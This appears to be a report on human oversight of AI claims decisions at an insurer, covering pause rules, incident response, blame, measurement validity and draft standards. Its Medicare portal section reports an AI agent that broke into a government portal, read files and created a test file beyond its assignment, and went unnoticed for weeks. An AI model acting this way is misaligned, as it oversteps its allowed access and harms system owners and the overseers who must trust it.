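The insurer should write its rule for pausing the AI in advance. For example, the AI stops issuing refusals if the override rate passes 7.1%, the weekly audit finds 12 errors, or the refusal rate passes 23.8%. Any one of these would trigger the pause without a reviewer or manager having to agree. With all three limits in place, the insurer could expect a false alarm about once every two years. A false alarm would do little harm if it delayed some letters by a day, but more if no one were available to decide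 the claims while the AI was off.

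## Incident response when review fails

An incident is an AI-assisted decision or action that caused harm or nearly did. Pausing the AI prevents new mistakes but does not help customers whose claims the insurer has already decided wrongly. The insurer also needs a plan for finding those customers, correcting their claims and working out why review did not protect them.

### What counts as an incident

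Review can fail in four ways.

| What went wrong | Example from the claims team | How the insurer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed the decision | A software fault sends out refusals that no reviewer has opened | Match the letters sent against the log of reviews |
| The reviewer passed an AI error | A reviewer accepts a wrongful refusal | Complaints, or an audit of accepted files |
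| The reviewer introduced an error | A reviewer overrides a correct payment | An audit of overridden files |
| The review came too late | A reviewer overrides a payment after the money has gone | Compare the times of the override and the payment |

An incident also includes a near miss, in which someone stops an error before it does harm. Other organisations use the word more narrowly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) notes that the OECD reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and calls a potentially harmful event an "AI hazard". An insurer that compares its incident count with the count in a public database should check which definition the database uses.

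Near misses usually provide more evidence than harmful incidents because the insurer knows about more of them. In the example week, the reviewers corrected 30 AI errors and let 20 through. The log contains the 30 corrections, although someone has to separate them from the 40 unnecessary overrides. If one in ten of the customers affected by the 20 missed errors complains, the insurer hears about two.

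Near misses, however, include only the errors that someone noticed. Reviewer B produces ten near misses a week and lets 40 errors through, so a fall in near misses may mean that reviewers are catching fewer errors. Most near misses need only a weekly count by type of claim, which would show changes such as a rise in wrongful refusals of storm claims from three a week to nine. The insurer should investigate a near miss individually when luck prevented the harm, as when a clerk happens to notice a wrongful refusal on the printer.

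### Declaring an incident and stopping the AI

The most detailed general guidance is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the April 2025 revision of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advice on cyberattacks. It explains that when the previous edition was written, most organisations recovered within a day or two and drew their lessons afterwards. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so it recommends sharing lessons as soon as someone identifies them. Most of the steps also apply to a mistaken claims decision.

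The insurer must first decide what triggers the plan. Breaching a limit it has set on the override rate, the audit or the refusal rate should trigger it automatically. A complaint, a reviewer's report or a warning from the supplier should also be enough to open an incident. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to give outsiders a way to report problems and to take those reports seriously.

They also advise managers to rank incidents by factors such as their effect on operations and how much the organisation can recover, rather than handle them in order of arrival. A simple scale for the claims team might look like this.

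| Severity | Criterion | Who takes charge | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One wrong decision that the insurer can fully reverse | Team leader | Correct the claim |
| Medium | The same fault in several claims, or one decision that is hard to reverse | Head of claims | Pause the AI for that type of claim |
| High | A fault that could affect any claim, or a customer going without urgent treatment | A named executive | Pause all AI decisions |

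If nobody knows how many claims a fault affects, the incident should start as high. The person in charge can lower the level later.

Someone must have the authority to stop the AI without asking permission. The faulty update raises the AI's errors from 50 to 120 a week. A team of reviewers like B would let 96 of the 120 through, or about 19 each working day, so waiting two days for a committee would add about 38 wrong decisions. The plan should name a person with this authority and a deputy for every shift. If the supplier runs the software, the contract should specify who can switch it off and how quickly.

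Stopping the AI leaves 1,000 claims a week for people to decide. If an adjuster needs 30 minutes to decide a claim from scratch, the work takes 500 hours, but five reviewers have only 187.5. They would finish 375 claims and leave 625 customers waiting. If most of the new errors are wrongful refusals, the insurer could have people decide only the claims the AI would refuse. At the 27% refusal rate in the earlier example, that would take 135 hours, but payments would get fewer checks.

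Manual work is not automatically the safest option. Suppose B's team would decide 900 of 1,000 claims correctly by hand. The same team would get about 867 right when reviewing the faulty AI, and 920 with the AI's previous version. Restoring the previous version is then the best of the three options, provided the supplier can do it and the update caused the fault. Whichever option the insurer chooses, it should set an end date, because a temporary arrangement can easily become permanent.

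### Finding 384 wrong decisions among 4,000

Before anyone repairs the AI, the insurer should save what the reviewers saw, including the AI's version, recommendation and explanation, the documents on the screen, and when the reviewers opened them. It should also record the length of the queue that day. If the plumber's report reached the file a week after the refusal, an investigator who opens the file now could wrongly conclude that the reviewer ignored it. Outcome bias would make this mistake more likely.

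Nelson and colleagues recommend protecting these records from changes and restricting access to them, partly because they may contain information about people suspected of misconduct. The Commission's draft lists overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files as changes that could prevent investigators from reconstructing events. A supplier that quickly installs a repair could destroy evidence of the fault, so the insurer should ask for a copy of the faulty version first.

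Suppose the update goes unnoticed for four weeks. This could easily happen if B's team watched only its override rate, because a chart with a one-in-nine chance of raising an alarm each week has about a 62% chance of raising no alarm in four weeks. A weekly audit of 100 random claims would have only about a 5% chance of raising no alarm in that time.

Over the four weeks, the AI makes 480 errors in 4,000 claims and the reviewers let 384 through. They also override about 148 correct recommendations, so about 532 final decisions are wrong. A senior adjuster who spent 30 minutes on each file would need 2,000 hours, or more than a year of work, to check them all.

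The insurer can shorten the search by running the AI's previous version on the same 4,000 files. Each recommendation is either to pay or to refuse, so one version is wrong wherever the two differ. If the update added 70 errors a week and fixed none of the old ones, the versions differ on 280 files. The reviewers corrected about 56 of these, which leaves 224 wrong decisions.

The adjuster should then check the other 188 files in which a reviewer overrode the AI, since about 148 of those overrides are mistakes. After reading 468 files, or 12% of the total, the adjuster has found 372 of the 532 wrong decisions.

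The update did not cause the remaining 160 AI errors. B's team lets 40 such errors through in an ordinary week, and nobody was looking for them. They affect about one in 22 of the 3,532 accepted files, and the insurer owes those customers a correct answer as much as it owes one to the customers affected by the update. It could recheck the refusals first, because a sick customer may be going without care, and invite everyone else to ask for a new review.

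### Telling customers, the supplier and the regulator

The insurer should correct claims as it finds them rather than wait for the search to end. When it writes to a customer, it should say that the refusal was wrong and explain when the money will arrive and how to claim for losses the refusal caused. The insurer might decide not to reclaim small wrongful payments from people who did nothing wrong. It should also tell the supplier at once, because other insurers may be using the same version.

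Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The Act defines "serious" as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report immediately after establishing that the AI caused the incident or probably did. The latest dates are:

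- 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, in most cases
- 10 days if someone has died
- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests across several member states

In some cases the deadline runs from when the deployer, the organisation using the system, learns of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately.

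Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the amended timetable, under which most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026. The reporting duty in Article 73 is not postponed, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027 at the earliest. This timetable suggests that the duty will probably have little practical effect before then.

Even then, the claims team's system may not count as high-risk, but the insurer would still answer to its insurance supervisor. The EU insurance authority issued an opinion in August 2025 on how existing insurance law applies to AI outside the Act's high-risk category, according to the association of Europe's actuaries (AAE, 2025).

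A provider may still have to report an incident that involved a reviewer. The Commission's draft guidance counts indirect harm, and gives the example of an AI that misreads a scan and leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. However, it excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". If the final guidance keeps that exclusion, a provider could avoid reporting an incident by attributing it to the reviewer.

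### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was still open. The operators misunderstood the state of the reactor, and much of the blame fell on them.

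Reviewer B is in a similar position. The insurer could dismiss B, whose name is on hundreds of wrong decisions, and close the incident, but a replacement with the same screen and the same 11 minutes per claim might do no better. The supplier released the faulty update, and managers decided how long B had for each claim. If the managers had measured B's catch rate, they also knew that B was already missing four errors in five before the update.

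There is still a good case for holding individual reviewers to account. A customer who loses cover because a reviewer never opened the file has a fair complaint against that reviewer. If reviewers face no consequences for skipping files, they have less reason to read them, and if the insurer blames every failure on "the system", no particular person has to change anything.

Both arguments apply to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The board also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and lacked adequate ways to address their complacency. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver's conduct deserved scrutiny, but punishing her did not fix how Uber ran its tests.

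Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as conditions for moral responsibility, and these conditions help to divide the blame fairly. If a reviewer had all three but skipped the file, the insurer can reasonably hold that reviewer responsible. If any was missing, the insurer should ask who designed the job that way. That may also be an individual, such as a manager who doubled the workload after seeing the catch rate fall.

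### Separating reviewer error from other causes

Nelson and colleagues recommend that investigators establish the sequence of events and then look for underlying causes. When a review fails, investigators can check for each likely cause.

| Possible cause | What to check | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | When overrides took effect, and what happened to reviewers who made them | Payments left before the override, or managers criticised reviewers who overrode the AI |
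| Interface | What was on the screen at the time | The fact that exposed the error was missing or hard to find |
| Workload | Catch rates on similar files on quiet and busy days | Reviewers catch many more errors on quiet days |
| Reviewer error | How colleagues perform on the same files under the same conditions | Colleagues catch most of the errors |

The comparison with colleagues only works if they don't know that the files went wrong, because almost anyone can find an error once told there is one. So the insurer can give them the files as planted cases. Suppose it gives three groups of colleagues the files containing 20 of the errors that B missed.

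| Conditions | Errors caught, of 20 |
|---|---|
| B's screen, 11 minutes per file | 5 |
| B's screen, 22 minutes per file | 6 |
| A screen that also lists the policy's extensions, 11 minutes per file | 15 |

These results suggest that the interface caused B's misses. Colleagues who used B's screen missed most of the same errors. More time barely helped, but the list of extensions did. If those colleagues had caught 16 errors, the insurer would have reason to examine B's training or check whether B had opened the files.

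The insurer chose errors that B had missed, so B's score on these files is zero, and a score of five does not show that the colleagues are better reviewers. With so few files, only large differences between the groups are informative. An incident may have more than one cause.

The files can then become permanent planted cases, with names and details changed so that reviewers do not recognise them. Reviewers' results on these cases help show whether a new screen or more training has helped. Before the AI restarts, the supplier should also run the repaired version on the 280 files where the old and new versions differed, and on fresh claims of the same type, because a repair might correct only the examples that the supplier has seen.

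### Measuring the response

Five measures describe how well an organisation responds:

- Time to detect runs from the first wrong decision or action until someone in the organisation recognises the incident.
- Time to contain runs from detection until no more wrong decisions take effect.
- Time to notify runs from detection until the affected people know.
- The share found internally is the number of incidents that the organisation's own staff or checks discovered, divided by all known incidents.
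- Recurrence is the share of incidents with a cause that the organisation had already recorded as fixed.

Suppose the supplier installs the faulty update on Monday 1 June. An audit reveals the fault on 29 June, a manager pauses the AI that morning, and the affected customers have their letters by 10 July. The time to detect is 28 days, the time to contain is a few hours and the time to notify is 11 days. Reporting only the time to contain would make the response look excellent, although nearly all the harm came before the pause. Detecting the fault two weeks earlier would have prevented 192 of the 384 missed errors.

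The share of incidents found internally can rise even if the insurer gets no better at finding them. If customers report five of the year's eight incidents and the insurer finds three, the share is 37.5%. If the insurer again found three the next year but customers reported only two, it would rise to 60%, though customers may have given up complaining. Measured recurrence depends on how broadly the insurer defines a cause. "Human error" would recur constantly, while "the screen omitted the flood extension" might never recur, even if other extensions were missing too.

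### The Medicare portal case

Few organisations publish the dates needed to calculate these measures. The dates are public for a 2026 incident in which one of OpenAI's AI agents breached the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The case shows how long an organisation can take to discover what its AI has done, although it involved no insurance reviewer or claims decision.

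Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. An internal agent without the usual safeguards was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to reach non-public data at another agency, it broke into the Medicare portal around 4 to 5am on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government by email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

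| Stage | Australian dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Access until OpenAI recorded the incident | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days at most |
| OpenAI's record until its email to the government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days at least |
| Access until the email | 19 June to 10 September | 83 days |
| Email until government staff noticed it | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours |

The first two figures are limits because OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August and may have known earlier. Some counts give 84 days in total. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* dates the access to 18 June, the US date, and the email to 10 September, the Australian date.

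Time to contain is harder to establish, because both the agent and the portal's weakness had to be contained. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had repairs under way on 14 September, 87 days after the access. Another intruder who knew of the weakness could have used it during that time.

OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, but Services Australia did not detect it. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. The incident therefore counts as found internally for OpenAI and externally for the agency.

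Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts, and that it had learned to inform people "even with partial information". Article 73, which did not apply to a breach in Australia, usually requires a report within 15 days of awareness, about half the time OpenAI took. It allows the first report to be incomplete so that missing facts don't delay it.

The choice of recipient caused further delay. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia's public address for reporting security weaknesses. Staff found the message during a daily sweep the following afternoon, but the news took nine days from the email to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon explains that OpenAI staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical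 counterparts. A severity scale that rated unauthorised access to a government system as high and named the officials to call might have prevented that. Time to notify should also be measured to when a responsible person acknowledges the message, not to when someone sends it.

This appears to be a case of missing review. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests and that an alarm sounds if they misuse the internet. He said this allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to a later hack within 48 hours. That is a large improvement, whether the 48 hours ran from the hack or from its discovery. But the later hack suggests that OpenAI had become faster at responding before it had reliably stopped its agents from breaking into other systems.

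Late detection has made the search for affected organisations expensive. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving its agents. In the week before the hearing, the company said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have AI models examine around 50 petabytes of data. Most of these facts come from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the breach appears, though the emails and the government's records support the main dates.

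### Whether drills help

A drill would probably have shown how slowly warnings moved through the inbox. Someone at Services Australia could have sent a realistic warning late on a Friday and timed how long it took to reach a person who could act.

There is little evidence, however, that drills improve the response to real incidents. Nelson and colleagues give exercises high priority because they may prepare staff and expose weaknesses in a plan, but offer no figures comparing organisations that hold drills with those that do not. The covert tests at airports show that a realistic exercise can measure whether people detect a threat, but not that it makes them better at dealing with one.

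The case for drills is stronger as a way of finding faults in the plan, because an organisation can see those faults directly. For the claims team, a morning would be enough:

1. The head of claims tells the manager on duty, without warning, that the latest update may be faulty. An observer times how long the manager takes to pause a test copy of the AI, and notes whether the manager asks anyone for permission.
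2. An analyst picks ten claims from the previous month and tries to reproduce exactly what the reviewer saw.
3. The analyst searches a set of old files for 20 wrong decisions that a senior adjuster has hidden there.
4. The team decides 20 claims by hand, so that the manager can compare their speed and accuracy with what the plan assumes.

If the analyst can reproduce only six of the ten screens during a drill, the insurer is not keeping enough evidence. The drill reveals this whether or not it makes people calmer or quicker. The insurer should use a different scenario each time, because a team that improves on a repeated scenario may have learned only that scenario.

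## Whether the measures are valid

A team can score higher on a test of judgment without judging any better. Suppose the insurer calls its reviewers' catch rate on planted cases a "judgment score". The name implies that reviewers with higher scores judge real claims better, which may not be true. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the quality it is named after. An insurer should have evidence of construct validity before using a score to promote reviewers or reassure a regulator.

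### Four questions to ask about a measure

The table applies four questions to the score on planted cases.

| Question | How to check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover the whole of judgment? | List what reviewers must do well and mark what the cases test | Every planted error is a wrongful refusal |
| Does it agree with other measures of judgment? | Compare it with catch rates from random audits | High scorers miss as many real errors as low scorers |
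| Does it predict later results? | Compare this quarter's scores with next quarter's audited errors | The scores and the later errors are unrelated |
| Does it stay put when irrelevant things change? | Change the customers' names or the order of the files | The score changes |

A measure that covers only part of the job can make a sensible decision look like a mistake. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with New York judges deciding whom to release before trial. A judge who seems bad at predicting missed court dates may be giving weight to something else, such as fairness between racial groups. The paper calls this measurement problem omitted-payoff bias. A claims reviewer who pays a doubtful $50 claim to spare a bereaved customer another letter would look inaccurate for the same reason.

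Agreement between two measures is weak evidence that either is valid if they share a flaw. If the same senior adjuster writes the planted cases and marks the rubrics, and misreads the storm clause, a reviewer who misreads it the same way will score well on both measures. The insurer should compare measures that different people produce by different methods.

Airport screeners' scores on planted images predicted their results in covert tests, which gives the measure some predictive validity. An insurer looking for the same pattern should compare reviewers within one type of claim, because reviewers who get easier claims can otherwise look more skilled.

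The override rate fails the last question because it rises when the AI gets worse, even if the reviewer works exactly as before. The insurer should also check that scores differ when the quality of judgment differs, since a score that never changed would be useless. For example, experienced adjusters should normally score higher than new recruits.

A test can be used for decades while these questions remain open. The Implicit Association Test, published in 1998, is meant to detect unconscious biases. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that psychologists still debate how well it predicts behaviour. They mention this debate because someone may develop a standard test for automation bias, and courts would then have to decide how much a result proves.

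### When nobody is sure of the right answer

Even a good measure of catch rates depends on someone deciding which recommendations were wrong. Suppose a senior adjuster reworks all 1,000 claims in a week and makes a mistake on 2% of them. The adjuster would wrongly mark 19 of the AI's 950 correct recommendations as errors and miss one of its 50 real errors. Of the 68 recommendations marked as errors, only 49 would be real errors. A perfect reviewer, who overrode the 50 real errors and nothing else, would therefore appear to catch only 72% of errors (49 of 68).

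Small mistakes in the ground truth have such a large effect because the AI's errors are rare. The insurer can reduce the problem by having a second adjuster rework the 68 marked files, which would take 34 hours at 30 minutes each. This helps less if both adjusters learned the same misreading of the policy.

For some decisions, people disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an AI that selects job applicants for interview. Its provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. The AI then invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise. The person overseeing it may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics. The numbers are also so small that inviting one more woman would make the rates equal.

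An insurer can test part of a reviewer's judgment without knowing the right answer. It makes two versions of a claim file that differ in one fact and randomly assigns them to different reviewers. Reviewers should refuse the claim more often if their version dates a leak before the policy began, but not if only the customer's name differs. This test complements a noise audit, though a team could pass both and still be too strict on every claim.

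### Refusals that nobody appeals

Often a right answer exists, but the insurer learns it only for some claims, and its own decisions affect which ones. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this the *selective labels problem*. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them.

Suppose the claims team refuses 400 claims in two weeks. Customers appeal 40 of the refusals, and the insurer overturns 20. These appeals don't show what share of all the refusals were wrong, so a manager could not justify reporting either 5% (20 of 400) or 50% (20 of 40).

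If the appeals reached the right answers, between 5% and 95% of the 400 refusals were wrong. The rate is 5% (20 refusals) if the 360 that were not appealed were all correct, and 95% (380 refusals) if they were all wrong.

The manager cannot narrow this range by assuming that the people who appeal are typical. Customers with a strong case have more reason to appeal, which would make the refusals nobody appealed correct more often than refusals overall. But a customer who is seriously ill, or who reads the language of the letter poorly, may accept a wrongful refusal, so appeals could stay low in the group that the AI treats worst.

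Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution for cases that are randomly assigned to decision-makers. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are known, and remove the ten that an algorithm rates as highest risk. They then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 commit a crime or miss court, the algorithm's selection was better. The method cannot assess defendants whom even the lenient judge would jail.

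Kleinberg and colleagues used the differences between judges in a similar way. They estimated that following the algorithm could cut crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people. The estimate came from a simulation, and judges given the algorithm's advice might not have followed it.

An insurer deciding whom to insure has the same problem as a judge deciding bail, because it never sees what claims a rejected applicant would have made. Refused claims are easier to check because the policy and the evidence still exist. The insurer can usually find out whether a refusal was right if it is willing to pay for the work.

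### Finding the missing answers

| Remedy | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blind second review: another reviewer decides the claim without seeing the first decision | About 73 hours for 400 refusals at 11 minutes each | Both reviewers may make the same mistake |
| Random audit: a senior adjuster reworks a random sample | 50 hours for 100 files | The sample may contain few errors |
| Random assignment of advice: software hides the AI's recommendation on randomly chosen files | Reviewers lose good advice on those files | It measures an average effect, not what happened on one file |
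| Delayed outcomes: the insurer waits for appeals, court rulings or new evidence | Little staff time | Answers arrive late and only for some claims |

For the 400 refusals, a random audit is the best place to start. Suppose a senior adjuster reworks 100 of the 360 that nobody appealed and finds eight wrong. At that rate, about 29 of the 360 would be wrongful refusals, and adding the 20 overturned on appeal gives 49, or about 12% of the 400. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is plausibly between 9% and 18%. The audit would take fifty hours and narrow the range from 90 percentage points to nine.

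Blind second review costs less per file, and the reviewers' disagreements show which files need an expert. If the two reviewers disagree on 40 of the 400 claims, the senior adjuster can settle those in 20 hours. The second reviewer must not see the first reviewer's decision or the AI's recommendation. The insurer still needs to audit a few of the files on which the reviewers agreed.

Randomly hiding the AI's advice measures how far the advice itself misleads people. The AI still makes a recommendation on every file, but the software shows it on only half. Suppose the AI wrongly recommends refusing 100 claims, and reviewers refuse 40% of the claims where they see the recommendation and 15% of those where they don't. The advice then adds 25 percentage points to the rate of wrongful refusals. About 50 wrong recommendations in each group are enough to detect a difference that large.

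This kind of trial matters because a single decision can rarely prove automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting a disputed process afterwards, with enough repeated decisions to detect a bias, would usually cost too much and take too long for a court case. They think experts will more often have to rely on records, for instance by checking timestamps for signs of inattention. An insurer that had already run a trial would have better evidence.

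Delayed outcomes cost little to collect but are easy to misread. If half of all appeals arrive within a month and the rest over the following year, last month's refusals will look better than last year's even if the decisions were no better. The insurer should compare groups of claims at the same age, for example by the share overturned within six months. However long the insurer waits, appeals data will not include customers who never complain.

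### What 20 planted cases can show

If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the observed catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the reviewer's long-run catch rate. With only 20 planted errors, the reviewer could plausibly be missing fewer than one error in ten or as many as two in five.

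Telling reviewers apart takes far more cases. The usual calculation for comparing two catch rates is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, and n is the number of planted errors each person or group must see. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For catch rates of 80% and 70%, n is about 290.

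If the insurer plants 20 errors a week among five reviewers, each reviewer sees four a week and would need about 17 months to see 290. By then, the AI and the reviewers may both have changed. Comparing the whole team before and after training is more realistic, because the team sees 290 planted errors in under 15 weeks.

A ranking of reviewers based on 20 cases each would mostly reflect luck. If one reviewer's true catch rate is 80% and another's is 70%, the better reviewer will score lower about 18% of the time and tie another 11%. Among five reviewers with the same true catch rate of 75%, the gap between the top and bottom scores would average about 22 percentage points.

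A manager can better estimate a reviewer's true catch rate by combining the reviewer's score with the team's average. Suppose the team averages 75%, and earlier data suggest that reviewers' true catch rates vary around it with a standard deviation of five points. If each reviewer is scored on 20 cases, chance alone adds a standard deviation of nearly ten points. Only about a fifth of the variation in scores (5² out of 5² + 9.7²) reflects real differences between people, so the best estimate for a reviewer who scores 90% is about 78%.

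The same arithmetic limits the check on whether two measures agree. Even if two 20-case tests measured judgment perfectly apart from chance, their scores would correlate at only about 0.2, so a low correlation would not prove that either test was invalid. The insurer also could not estimate the correlation usefully with five reviewers, so it would need to pool data with other teams.

Small tests can still reveal a serious problem. A reviewer who catches six of 20 has an interval of about 15% to 52%, entirely below the interval for the colleague who caught 16. If both saw cases of similar difficulty, the manager should look at that reviewer's screen and files now rather than wait 17 months.

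### How reviewers react to being measured

If the insurer makes the override rate a target, reviewers can meet it without improving. Suppose Reviewer A, who overrides 5% of recommendations and gets 98% of final decisions right, has to reach 7%. A needs 20 more overrides in 1,000 files and has to choose them from the 950 recommendations A would otherwise accept, only ten of which are wrong. If A picks at random, nearly all 20 new overrides will replace a right answer with a wrong one, and A's accuracy will fall to about 96%. On claims with amounts, A could instead meet the target without assessing the claims, by making trivial changes such as $900 to $905.

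A maximum override rate would have the opposite effect, because reviewers who had reached it would accept recommendations they doubted. The UK regulator's earlier advice to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI could also encourage token overrides, though the regulator asked for evidence of genuine assessment too. Laux and Ruschemeier see a similar danger in the EU AI Act. Because Article 14 mentions only the tendency to rely on AI too much, providers may design systems that encourage people to reject good advice. Those mistakes would then harm the organisation using the system and the people affected by its decisions. Their argument is a legal one about incentives, and nobody has yet measured the effect.

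Field evidence from other kinds of work shows how strongly people can respond to targets. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes a target for English ambulance services to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" recorded times to bring them under eight minutes. Some services probably did get faster, but the reported times could not show by how much.

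People also take more care while someone is watching. Srigley and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance Monitoring*, used electronic sensors to record each time staff at a Canadian hospital took soap or hand gel from a dispenser. Staff did so about three times as often when an auditor was in sight as when none was. A hospital that relied on its auditors' counts would have badly overestimated how often staff cleaned their hands.

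Neither study involved people reviewing AI, so the size of the effect on claims reviewers is unknown. Planting test cases without telling reviewers which ones they are avoids part of the problem. But if the insurer announces that March is a test month, reviewers may spend 14 minutes on each file in March and 9 in April. Comparing review times and audited errors across the two months would show whether this happened.

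The insurer should also keep at least one measure out of its targets and bonuses. If planted-case scores rise from 70% to 85% while a random audit finds as many missed errors as before, the reviewers have probably adapted to the planted cases. They have less reason to adapt to the audit if the insurer keeps its results out of individual appraisals.

### When the AI changes

Reviewers' scores can also change because the AI has. If a reviewer catches 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones, and the supplier releases an update that removes 20 of the easy errors, the reviewer's overall catch rate will fall even if they still catch the same percentage of each kind.

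| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Errors caught | Catch rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 30 | 20 | 33 of 50 | 66% | 17 |
| After the update | 10 | 20 | 15 of 30 | 50% | 15 |

The catch rate falls by 16 percentage points because the AI has improved, even though the reviewer is as good as before and lets fewer errors through. A manager who compared this quarter with last would wrongly blame the reviewer for the drop.

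The insurer should record the AI's version with every decision, report catch rates separately for each type of error, and start a new series after a major update. It can also keep a core of planted cases the same across updates, so that a change in the score on them cannot come from a change in the errors. It still has to refresh the rest of the set.

### Checklists or tests

An outside auditor faces the same choice of measures as the manager. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ends of a range. At one end, the auditor uses a checklist based on Article 14 of the AI Act to check whether overseers have been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and whether the system has a stop button. At the other end, researchers have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure whether they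 detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, such as different explanations or working conditions.

Checklists are quick and cheap, and an auditor can use much the same checklist at many organisations. But an auditor can tick every item without learning whether oversight reduces any risk. Langer and colleagues also doubt that anyone could write a complete list, because each item can lead to more specific ones, such as how many hours a person may safely monitor a system.

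Tests provide direct evidence of effectiveness but cost more and require people who know how to design and interpret studies. One study is rarely enough, because a result from hiring, for example, may not apply to medicine. An organisation must also decide how often to repeat the test, for instance after each AI update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues worry that small businesses that cannot afford a compliance department may put off using AI because they do not know what would satisfy the law.

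Vague requirements also create the opposite risk. Without a testable standard, an organisation can describe whatever it already does as the best possible oversight. Langer and colleagues warn that this is especially likely when an auditor asks the organisation for its reasons only after the system is in place.

They suggest combining the methods, for example by adding a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. Testing only then would miss the worst cases, where the checklist gives a clear but wrong result. A team of reviewers like B could have certificates in automation bias, full authority and a working stop button, yet catch only 20% of errors. A sounder rule would be to test at least a sample of the organisations that pass the checklist.

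Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of Article 14 also supports testing. They argue that a provider cannot meet the duty to make people aware of automation bias just by printing a warning, because the article requires oversight to be effective, and nobody can know whether a warning worked without checking. A provider's own test would be incomplete, however, because the provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the insurer controls the workload and the training. Reviewers who do well in the provider's laboratory may do badly when they have 2,000 claims a week to review.

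Testing need not take much of the claims team's time. Reviewing 20 planted errors takes under four hours of staff time a week, plus the time to prepare them. But a hospital that makes 30 rare and complex decisions a year may only be able to manage the checklist and a close reading of each file.

### What the draft standards add

Standards bodies are turning oversight requirements into more specific guidance, but neither of the two main documents was final when its status was last confirmed. The international one, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), covers human control and monitoring of AI systems throughout their life, in any type of organisation. A 12-week ballot on the draft opened on 24 November 2025, and the German committee took public comments on it until 16 February 2026.

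The European document, EN 18229-3, matters more for the AI Act. According to its scope in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It would affect an insurer that buys a claims system mostly through the supplier. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026, with comments due by 7 October.

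The draft's contents include requirements for overriding and reversing outputs, and clauses on overload and reaction time. In DIN's edition, one clause covers awareness of automation bias and another covers testing for it. Having two clauses suggests that the drafters distinguish between warning people and finding out whether the warning worked. But the testing clause takes up less than a page, so it is unlikely to prescribe a complete test with sample sizes and a pass mark.

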